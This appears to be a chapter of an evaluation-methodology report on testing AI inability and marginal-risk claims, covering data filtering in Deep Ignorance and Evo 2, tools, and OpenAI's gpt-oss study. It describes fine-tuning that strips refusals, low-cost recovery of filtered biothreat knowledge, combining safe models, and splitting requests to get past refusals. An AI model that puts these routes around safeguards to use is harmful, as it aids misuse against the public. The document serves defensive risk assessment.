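The s1 run falls into the lowest of Zhang's five money tiers, under $1,000, but requires the fourth of the five skill levels. A novice with $1,000 could afford the run and still be unable to do it, so a dollar figure alone isn't enough to determine who can do something.

A hypothetical job requires fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 specialist examples that nobody has published. Writing the examples takes 500 hours, the engineering takes 20, and a beginner first needs 300 hours of study. Skilled work costs $100 an hour, everyone works 40 hours a week, and under the claim, the job must be finished within three months.

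| | Novice working alone | Funded group that hires five specialists | State laboratory with ten specialists on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $14 | $14 | Uses its own chips |
| Study | 300 hours | None | None |
| Engineering and examples | 520 hours | $52,000 | 520 hours of staff time |
| Time needed | About 20 weeks | Under 3 weeks | Under 2 weeks |
| Done within three months? | No | Yes | Yes |

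If someone publishes the 1,000 examples, the novice needs only 320 hours, or eight weeks, and meets the deadline. The funded group's bill falls to about $2,000, and the release makes little difference to the state laboratory.

A novice may not have to modify a model at all. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and stress how these groups affect one another. They expect the risk from modifying the largest models to lie mainly with well-resourced actors, because the work takes so much computing power and expertise. But once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, ordinary users can download it. The effort and expense that remain for a novice are therefore those of doing the work or of using what someone else has released, whichever are lower.

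In the formula for an inability claim, both the cost and the budget should carry a label for the actor *a*:

$$\mathrm{cost}_a(p) \le B_a$$

Companies often leave this label vague. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that some use terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Magic, which develops AI for coding, has a much more specific policy that describes a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

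Past attacks give some idea of realistic budgets. Zhang cites an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on making sarin, a nerve agent. A claim that assumes a $50,000 budget would cover most of those plots but neither of these far deadlier operations. Zhang puts the cost of large-scale malicious fine-tuning between $1 million and $10 million, in line with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for an adversary.

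### Pricing a download too high or too low

Counting what others have already spent to create a free resource is a mistake, because it makes an inability claim too reassuring. For example, s1 is available to download and solves at least half of the 30 competition problems. A developer would therefore be wrong to argue that nobody with $100,000 could obtain such a model on the grounds that training the starting model alone costs $5 million.

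The opposite mistake is to assume that a free download is also free to use, for example that every hobbyist can run Kimi K3.1 Pro privately because the weights are free. In an inability claim about hobbyists, this assumption is cautious because it credits them with more than they can do. But when a developer compares a new model with what people already have, it makes the result too reassuring. The developer could argue that a small model that runs on a laptop adds nothing because Kimi K3.1 Pro is already public, even though most hobbyists cannot run a private copy of it.

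Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to copy, but an accurate entry for it would also include the cost of running it, about $48 an hour on rented H100s at 2026 prices, and the need for someone who knows how to make three machines work together.

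## Testing the model together with public data, tools and models

The author of a claim first decides which public resources count and what they cost to use. The evaluators then have to list the ones relevant to the task, give the model access to them, and report its results with and without each one.

Evaluators can start the list by looking at how the model fails. If it lacks facts, they look for a dataset that contains them. If it has the facts but fails partway through long tasks, they look for agent software. They also look for public models that are already good at the task. They have to install the software, check that it works, and put the data in a form the model can read. Otherwise the test may mostly measure whether the model happened to find the right download page.

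Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot correctly transcribe half the pages in an archive of eighteenth-century letters. Three public resources might help: a dataset of transcribed pages, a tool that cuts scanned pages into lines, and an open-weight model for old handwriting. The results could look like this:

| Public resources the model can use | Pages transcribed correctly |
|---|---|
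| None | 5% |
| Tool | 10% |
| Dataset | 30% |
| Open-weight model | 35% |
| Tool and open-weight model | 40% |
| Tool and dataset | 45% |
| Dataset and open-weight model | 60% |
| All three | 65% |

No single addition gets the model to 50%, so a developer who tried them one at a time would conclude that the claim is true. Adding both the dataset and the open-weight model shows that the claim is false, while the tool makes little difference. The evaluators should also test the three resources without the model they are judging, because if those reach 60% by themselves, the model adds little.

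### Withholding text from a language model

Some claims that a model lacks an ability rest on its developer having removed certain material from the training data. Such a claim holds only if nobody can use public data to restore the ability.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with text about biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on all the data and others on filtered versions. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of suspect keywords, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The test used harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

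| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictly filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-related questions, all four answers visible | 42.97% | 35.37% |
| Threat-related questions, each answer judged separately | 36.34% | 24.44% |
| General knowledge and language, average of four tests | 56.05% | 55.53% |

The team first had to fix the multiple-choice test. On the original version, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, and three other models each answered the same 405 questions correctly from the answer choices alone. The strictly filtered model scored 49% on those 405, but this reflects flaws in the questions more than the model's knowledge of biology.

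O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of threat-related scientific papers, less than 0.06% of the amount in the original training. They report that the models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

Supplying the text directly worked much better. On a new set of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a summary of a paper that contained the answer, because the filter had removed their knowledge but not their ability to read. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, blocked this. However, none of the models withstood further training and supplied text at the same time. An evaluator who tried only one of these methods could have passed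 a model that fails when they are combined.

### Putting viruses back into Evo 2

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes an open-weight model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. For safety, its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. Many viral genomes are public, so two teams used the 7-billion-parameter version to test whether further training on them would supply what the original training had left out.

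In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of an open-weight genome language model on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and, as a control, another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. They then tested how well the original and both copies predicted the effects of mutations in a virus that none of them had seen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The original and the control did no better than guessing. The copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59, and a specialized tool for the same task scored 0.8.

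They also measured how well each version predicted 12 viral genomes they had held back, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). The median was 3.83 for the original, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the version trained on human viruses. The control therefore showed about a third of the improvement, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Without the control, the added data would have looked more effective than it was.

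Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, had Evo 2 rank mutations in human viruses by their effect and compared its ranking with laboratory measurements. Further training for 28.9 H100-hours raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. This is close to the result of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses, but it is still weak, and Wei and colleagues don't consider Evo 2 readily exploitable. The gains from training on some viruses also carried over quickly to closely related species, but much less to more distant ones.

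Their more surprising result came from the original model, with no further training. They fitted a simple statistical formula to its internal activity instead of using its output, with several thousand measured mutations as examples. The correlation was 0.159, nearly five times the 0.034 that had earlier served as evidence that Evo 2 contained little information about human viruses. Some of that correlation came from the examples, since the same method reached about 0.10 with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with no training on genomes. But the earlier low score still depended heavily on how the testers had measured it.

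### Why the results differ

Filtering looks durable in *Deep Ignorance* but fragile in the work on Evo 2. This apparent disagreement is hard to resolve, partly because people outside the company or laboratory that trained a model usually cannot see how it would have performed without the filter. Black and colleagues had no copy of Evo 2 trained with the viruses included, so they could not measure how much of the lost ability they had recovered.

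Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for a different type of model in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. In the largest, filtering lowered the correlation on viral mutations by 0.124 and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Further training on the removed proteins restored average performance. For the most expensive measure, this cost $47 to $79, assuming $4 per H100-hour. They concluded that filtering is moderately effective but not durable.

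The amount of computing was much the same in both cases. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the further training in *Deep Ignorance* took about

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (305 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

The largest protein model needed between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to recover. O'Brien and colleagues called their models tamper-resistant because earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred training steps. Maiwald and colleagues called theirs fragile because recovery cost only $80. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100. Even if that took several times as much training, neither filter would give much support to an inability claim that assumes a $1,000 budget, provided the data is available.

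That proviso matters more for text than for sequences. The relevant protein data is mostly public, and Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding and preparing it from their estimate. O'Brien and colleagues used text that researchers have to apply to access, from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They think that good training data, rather than computing, may become the main obstacle for an attacker, at a cost of perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. A suitable public dataset would remove that obstacle.

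The type of knowledge probably matters too. A quiz question often depends on one fact, which a model has to read somewhere, but related viruses share patterns, so a model can learn something about one from the genomes of others. Data that a filter allows can also help. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations. The unfiltered model also gained from this training and stayed ahead. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists when models can learn dangerous abilities from harmless data as an open question, and notes that the success of filtering may depend on the details of how developers do it.

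The effect of filtering training data depends on how finely the filter cuts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, withheld medical text from the training of models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing whole documents left the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the compute. When individual words and phrases were removed instead, the equivalent fraction was one seven-thousandth. Undoing this finer filter took 13 times as much further training as undoing a leading method for erasing knowledge from a finished model.

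Rathi and Radford found, as did the protein team, that filtering does more damage to the withheld ability in larger models. But larger medical models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while larger protein models needed a larger share. These shares are not directly comparable, because Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, whereas every protein model got the same amount of data. For a claim that specifies a budget, the total amount of training needed to recover is more useful than the share, and it rose with size among the protein models.

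Evaluators should therefore restore the withheld material in every way the claim's budget allows, by putting it in the prompt, training the model further on it, and doing both together. *The time window before biological AI spreads* similarly argues that evaluations of biological models should account for plausible gains from additional data.

### Adding tools to an unchanged model

Tools can change a result without further training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early estimate of how much in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed published improvements of five types: tools such as web browsers, better prompts, agent software, methods for choosing among several answers, and methods for generating training data. For each improvement, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. Most matched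 more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use an improvement typically cost less than 1% of what its original training cost.

Later experiments measured the gains directly. The software that makes s1 keep thinking helped it solve two more problems out of 30, while changing the agent program more than doubled GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score on PostTrainBench. Nobody has converted these gains into training compute, so they neither confirm nor refute the fivefold figure. But they vary a lot, so an evaluator can't test a model without tools and then add a standard allowance for them.

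Tools can also make a known result easier to reproduce. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe how Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to repeat much of the Evo 2 experiment in a weekend for about $760. The original had taken an expert several weeks. Perplexity on the held-out genomes fell from 3.60 to 3.09, but with so few genomes the drop was again not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues consider the risk from this particular model low because other public models already do better at such tasks.

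They also explain that the comparison with the expert is loose because another group had meanwhile published training code that the expert did not have, so the time saved could be due to the agent, the code or both. Separating their effects would take four groups of people: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. An evaluator who reports only "with tools" and "without tools" likewise can't tell how much each tool contributed, or what would happen if one of them disappeared or improved.

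The evaluators should also keep the weights, the budget and the number of attempts the same and change only the tool. If the model gets ten hours with the new agent program and one hour with the old, a difference in results may be due to the extra time.

### Other models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that models judged safe individually can achieve together what none of them can alone. As with companies A and B earlier, two models can therefore pass separately but fail as a pair. If a claim counts open-weight models as free resources, at least one test has to let the model being tested work with them, and the pass mark has to apply to their joint result.

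Closed models are not public resources, but an attacker may still be able to pay for access, so a thorough test includes them, with the fees counted against the claim's budget. Specialized programs deserve the same attention as chatbots. In biology, the output of one tool can become the input of another, which Black and colleagues call the "daisy-chain" problem, so assessing each tool by itself often misses the risk of the tools combined.

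### Choosing a few strong combinations

One objection is that there are too many combinations for any developer to test before a release. With *n* resources there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible sets, so ten resources give 1,024, and each set needs repeated attempts.

Most of them are unnecessary. Additional resources can only add to what is possible, so the evaluators can start by giving the model everything on the list. If it fails by a wide margin, smaller sets are unlikely to succeed. If it succeeds within the budget, the claim is false and the remaining runs only serve to find out why. They need one run with nothing added, one with everything, one with each resource alone and one with each resource missing:

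$$1 + 1 + n + n = 2n + 2$$

For ten resources, that makes 22 sets instead of 1,024.

Both kinds of partial run are useful. If either of two datasets would be enough, removing one changes nothing, so both look worthless until the evaluators try each alone. In the archive example, neither the dataset nor the open-weight model was enough without the other, so trying each alone could have made both look worthless. Even both kinds of run together can miss a useful resource. A model given ten resources may ignore the one that matters or waste its time on the rest, so the evaluators should also run some attempts in which a person points it to the most promising ones.

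The harder choice is what goes on the list. A few rules cover most of it:

- If the claim rests on missing material, include that material and close relatives of it. The results on related viruses suggest that a dataset can help without containing the exact item.
- Include the public tool with the best record on similar tasks, even if it is narrow. The specialized tool scored 0.8 where the retrained Evo 2 scored 0.59.
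- Include the strongest open-weight model that the people in the claim could afford to run.
- Leave out near-duplicates. Five similar agent programs will mostly fail in the same way.

People outside the development team should help with the list, because developers may know a model's intended uses better than its other possible uses. Evaluators should also put real effort into testing each item, since trying a dataset once with default settings hardly counts as a test. OpenAI made this kind of effort when it estimated the worst that others could do with its gpt-oss models by training them itself.

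### What a failed test shows

A failed test only shows that certain procedures did not work with certain resources, at a certain cost and in a certain number of attempts. The number of attempts matters more than it may seem. If a model fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker can also try again. At 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

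$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

This assumes that the attacker can recognize a success, which is easy for a computer exploit but often hard for anything that needs a laboratory. Black and colleagues note that people misusing a model can tolerate failure much better than legitimate users can, so an average score can be misleading. A model that is usually wrong but occasionally produces something dangerous may pose more risk than one that is consistently mediocre.

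They propose "rule-out" evaluations, which aim to show with enough confidence that a harm is absent or acceptably unlikely. Such a test must be sensitive, meaning that it rarely misses an ability the model has. Evaluators can check this by running the same procedure on a model known to have the ability in hidden form. If the procedure can't bring out the ability there, its failure on another model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. In a check of this kind, *Deep Ignorance* found that the training that made slow progress on models trained on filtered data quickly undid safeguards in models that had learned the material, so the slow progress was probably not due to incompetent training.

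Whether scores are still rising also helps evaluators judge if a low score shows inability. In the weekend experiment with Evo 2, the model was still improving when the run ended after 350 steps, so its final score was not its limit. A score that stays flat while evaluators double the data, the time and the number of attempts is much better evidence of inability. Even then, it is worth trying more than one way of asking, given the low score that Wei and colleagues overturned.

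A usable report of failure for the archive might read: "With the public dataset, the line-cutting tool and the open-weight model as of 1 December, $5,000 of computing and 200 pages, the model transcribed at most 22% correctly, and doubling the computing added one percentage point." A reader who knows of a better dataset can then see that nobody has tried it.

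## Measuring what the model adds to resources already available

The archive test measured *A*, the model's success rate when it had every useful public resource. Evaluators who repeat such a test without the model measure *P*, the success rate with the public resources alone. An inability claim concerns *A*, while a claim about marginal risk concerns the difference, *A* − *P*.

Suppose a developer claims that people who have its model will succeed at a dangerous task less than half the time. The developer runs both tests at release and again a year later, with whatever resources are public by then.

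| | At release | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| *A*: model and public resources | 45% | 55% |
| *P*: public resources alone | 30% | 50% |
| Is the inability claim true? | Yes | No |
| *A* − *P*: what the model adds | 15 points | 5 points |

The model is the same in both columns. During the year someone published a better dataset, which helped people without the model more than people with it because it provided some of the same help as the model. The inability claim, which had held by 5 points, is now false, but the risk the model adds has fallen by two thirds.

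In 1,000 attempts, the number of successes rises from 450 to 550, but the number that depend on the model falls from 150 to 50. Withdrawing the model after a year would therefore prevent only 50 successful attacks, while a government would have to prepare for all 550. A developer that reports only the 5-point increase describes its own contribution accurately but omits most of the danger.

In principle *A* cannot be lower than *P*, because anyone who has the model can choose not to use it. If *A* is lower than *P* in a test, the cause may be chance or poor elicitation. In a trial with human novices, the model may also have misled them.

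Chance matters more for the difference than for *A*, since both measurements contribute errors. With 200 attempts on each side, the standard error of the 5-point difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200} + \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{200}} \approx 0.05$$

The 95% range runs from about −5 to +15 points, so the test cannot distinguish a model that adds nothing from one that adds as much as it did at release. Measuring the difference to within 2 points would take nearly 4,800 attempts on each side.

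### Counting public resources on one side only

The subtraction works only if *A* and *P* include the same public resources. Suppose that at release the model succeeds 25% of the time without public resources, and people with neither the model nor public resources succeed 5% of the time. Four comparisons are then possible.

| Where public resources count | Subtraction | What the model seems to add |
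|---|---|---|
| On both sides | 45 − 30 | 15 points |
| Only in the baseline | 25 − 30 | −5 points |
| Only with the model | 45 − 5 | 40 points |
| On neither side | 25 − 5 | 20 points |

People will use the model together with the open-weight models, datasets and tools already online, and with this combination they succeed 45% of the time. A developer who counts the online resources only in the baseline will conclude that the model is harmless, because people do better with those resources alone than with the model alone.

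A critic who counts public resources only on the model's side of the comparison makes the opposite error and blames the model for everything its users achieve, including what they could have done without it. Leaving these resources out of both sides is consistent, but the 20 points then apply only where nobody has internet access.

The error is harder to spot when a developer makes both kinds of claim in one document. It could cite the 25% as evidence that the model lacks the capability and the 30% baseline as evidence that the model adds nothing. Both figures may be accurate, but the developer would be assuming in the first claim that users have no public resources and in the second that they have all of them.

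The two sides of the comparison also have to match in budget, skill, time and elicitation, so *P* leaves out any open-weight model that the people the claim is about can't afford to run.

### The origin of the comparison

European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) cite it as an early use of marginal risk. They consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than total risk because catastrophes are rare and hard to predict.

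The analogy with transport is imperfect because a new signaling system usually replaces the old one, whereas people can use a new AI model alongside the models they already have. When one signaling system replaces another that is equally dangerous, the total risk stays the same.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that showing an open-weight model can help with something harmful is not enough to show that it adds risk, because closed models, search engines and older software may help just as much. The paper proposes a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk open models add to what already exists. The assessor specifies the threat, establishes how much risk exists without open models, describes the existing defenses, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could respond to it, and states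 the uncertainties and assumptions. The paper applies this framework to several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and finds that research at the time was insufficient to characterize the marginal risk.

*A* − *P* is mainly evidence for the fourth step. A model could raise the success rate at writing fraudulent emails by 15 points and still cause little extra harm if mail filters block the messages regardless of who writes them. It could also cause more harm than one would expect from a 15-point increase if it lets one person make a thousand attempts instead of ten.

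More than two years later, Tse and colleagues still found that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with existing alternatives. They also propose adjusting the amount of scrutiny to how an open-weight release compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and outside audits, and one well below them would get simpler checks. This could result in too little testing for misuse that requires changing a model's weights. An attacker usually can't change a closed model's weights, so a release well below the best closed models could still be the best model available for that purpose.

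### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made one of the most thorough comparisons of this kind before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, but that measure is of little use for a model that anyone can retrain. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They did not release the retrained models.

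They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure computing budget. Such an adversary could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training. To represent the most sophisticated attackers, the team used OpenAI's own best training methods. Some of the data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have, so the results are closer to an upper bound on what a novice could achieve alone.

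The team compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The open-weight models are public resources, so they belong in *P*, and comparing gpt-oss with them shows how much it adds. The comparison with o3 is the basis for a form of inability argument. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If gpt-oss scores below o3, it should be below High too, provided the tests measure the abilities that matter.

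#### Biology

For biology, the team used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests. This approximates what an attacker could get from the normal version by tricking it or splitting a request into harmless parts. The table shows how the retrained gpt-oss compared.

| Test | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
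| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experiments that are not described online | Worse | Significantly better than the competitors |
| Average of four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

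SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so the last row does not include them.

The long-answer test shows why the team also tested a retrained version of the model. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one beat the expert score of about 20%. On debugging protocols, even the retrained version scored below the experts.

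Without retraining or web browsing, gpt-oss performed about as well as open-weight models that were already available. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near its level.

#### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity tests included capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. On the professional-level challenges, retraining raised the score slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The team also used five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to combine several steps. No model succeeded in any of them without hints.

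Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the fact that the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, which left no refusals to remove. Web browsing didn't help much either. The retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its runs, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The model mostly failed in more general ways, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

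Repeated attempts could partly make up for this. The team estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer might manage that many, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

The only comparison model in cybersecurity was o3. The study is therefore evidence of what gpt-oss could do in this field in 2025, but it did not measure what gpt-oss added to the open-weight models people already had.

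#### The conclusion about added risk

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed "a minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models". They thought it might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

"Minimal" is a judgment about the results, and the study did not set in advance how large an addition would be too large. The model's clearest lead over the other open-weight models was also on the troubleshooting test, which used protocols that experts had written from their own laboratory work and that were not available online. Such a test may be better evidence of real ability than one whose source material is online, so the model may add more capability than the average suggests. Most of the results still support the conclusion that the addition was small.

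The finding that all the tested models were below High in cybersecurity is out of date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) placed the company's Astra model at Critical, the level above High. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that built working attacks on Firefox, has also raised *P*.

### The effect of retraining only one side

The team did not have the capacity to retrain the other open-weight models, and says that this underestimates what those models could do at worst. The effect on the result is easy to work out. Suppose that the retrained gpt-oss scores 60% on some test and the best rival, as released, scores 56%. The measured difference is 4 points. If the same training would raise the rival to 59%, the true difference is 1 point. In general,

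$$G_{\text{retrained}} - R_{\text{retrained}} \;\le\; G_{\text{retrained}} - R_{\text{released}}$$

where *G* is the score of gpt-oss and *R* that of the rival, as long as competent retraining does not make the rival worse. The unequal treatment makes *P* too low and the added risk too high. It therefore works against OpenAI's conclusion, which makes the finding of a small difference more credible.

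The bias is probably substantial in biology. Wallace and colleagues say most of the improvement there came from removing refusals and adding the browser, neither of which is specific to gpt-oss. They partly corrected for this by including Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appears to combine DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. They also worked around rival models' refusals instead of scoring them as failures.

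The same bias would make a large difference much less informative. If the retrained gpt-oss had scored 30 points higher than the competing models, which were not retrained, nobody could have told how much of the gap came from gpt-oss itself and how much from the retraining.

A few other problems could have made the added risk look too small:

- The team may not have brought out everything gpt-oss can do. Its training data was limited and its agent software simple, and it did not put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.
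- Despite the finding by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt on combined models, it tested gpt-oss only by itself, so the scores may be lower than *A*.
- Test scores leave out the cost of using a model. At half a byte per parameter, gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on one H100, while Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, needs at least seven. For someone who can rent only one chip, Kimi K2 isn't part of *P*.

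Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the first of these problems, and add that models may differ in ways the scores don't measure, such as how easy they are to run or retrain. No one has measured these effects, so the net bias is uncertain. But only a large error in the gpt-oss results would overturn the conclusion for an attacker with a seven-figure budget who can afford to run any of the models.

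The scores of rival models without further training also understate what people could already do. This bias makes OpenAI's marginal claim cautious, but it would make an inability claim too reassuring, so a developer writing an inability claim should not rely on these scores. Since its release, gpt-oss has become part of *P*. The next developer should include it at the level a funded group could reach by retraining it, rather than at the level of the version that refuses, which is only the group's starting point.

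### Rivals' models in company policies

OpenAI used the comparison to help decide on a release. Some companies' policies also allow it to affect which safeguards a model gets. By October 2025, 13 organizations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors' models. The table gives the 2025 clauses for five companies and the 2026 clause for Anthropic.

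| Company and date of policy | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can affect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires for its own models |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Similar public models with weaker security | How strongly it protects its weights against theft |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | Whether the model reaches the critical threshold |
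| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools, including open-weight models | Whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and tools such as internet search | Whether the model crosses a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Competitors' models and safeguards | Whether to proceed when the risk from AI across the industry is high |

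These clauses differ in their consequences. Google DeepMind's is fairly easy to defend, since a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one anyone can download. Microsoft and Amazon use the comparison to decide how dangerous a model is, and neither clause mentions lowering safeguards because a rival has done so.

Under Meta's clause, a model reaches the critical threshold only if the harm "would not occur without this particular model". If two or more companies release equally dangerous models, each can say the harm would have happened without its model, so none of the models reaches the threshold. Suppose five public models each allow people to succeed half the time, and using several together does not raise that rate. Removing any one model would leave the success rate unchanged, so each has zero marginal risk, even though together they account for all the successes.

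Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, though exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some legal systems would still hold all five liable.

#### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for relaxing its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

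In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which compares the help a model gives novices in biology and chemistry with tools available in 2021. The earlier framework remained in use. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the earlier one in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so its clause on rivals may have changed since.

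#### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. By May 2025, the policy said that the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

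Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. In place of the 2025 clause, the policy has rules about what Anthropic must do when it justifies proceeding partly by citing the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway.

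If the risk from such systems across the industry is high, Anthropic must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also discuss the benefits of going ahead and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must explicitly approve the risk report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

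### When a rival's model leaves the risk unchanged

These clauses rest on the idea that safeguards on one model do little good if people can get the same help from another. According to Williams and colleagues, this is true of misuse only if people who intend harm know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

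The first two conditions matter because *P* describes what people can do with public resources if they find and use them. Take the figures from a year after release, when *A* is 55% and *P* is 50%, and suppose that only 60 of every 100 would-be attackers know about the public resources. For them, the model raises success from 50% to 55%. The other 40 would succeed 5% of the time without the model and 25% with it. On average, the model adds

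$$0.6 \times (55 - 50) + 0.4 \times (25 - 5) = 11 \text{ points}$$

That is more than twice the 5 points measured in the test. The calculation assumes that everyone knows about the new model, which is realistic for a famous chatbot. The 40 also include attackers who know about an open-weight model but can't run it. Williams and colleagues point out that switching from a closed model to an open-weight one may be particularly costly.

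The third condition mostly concerns how the developer measures *A*. A correct measurement includes using the developer's model and the rival's together, so the difference already reflects any gain from combining them.

The three conditions apply only to misuse. The number of harmful accidents, such as bad medical advice, depends on how many people use poorly protected models. If a second company with 100 million users lowers its safeguards to match a rival's, those users face a new risk, however bad the rival's model already was. The risk of losing control of an AI system can also add up across models. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>2</sup>, or about 2%.

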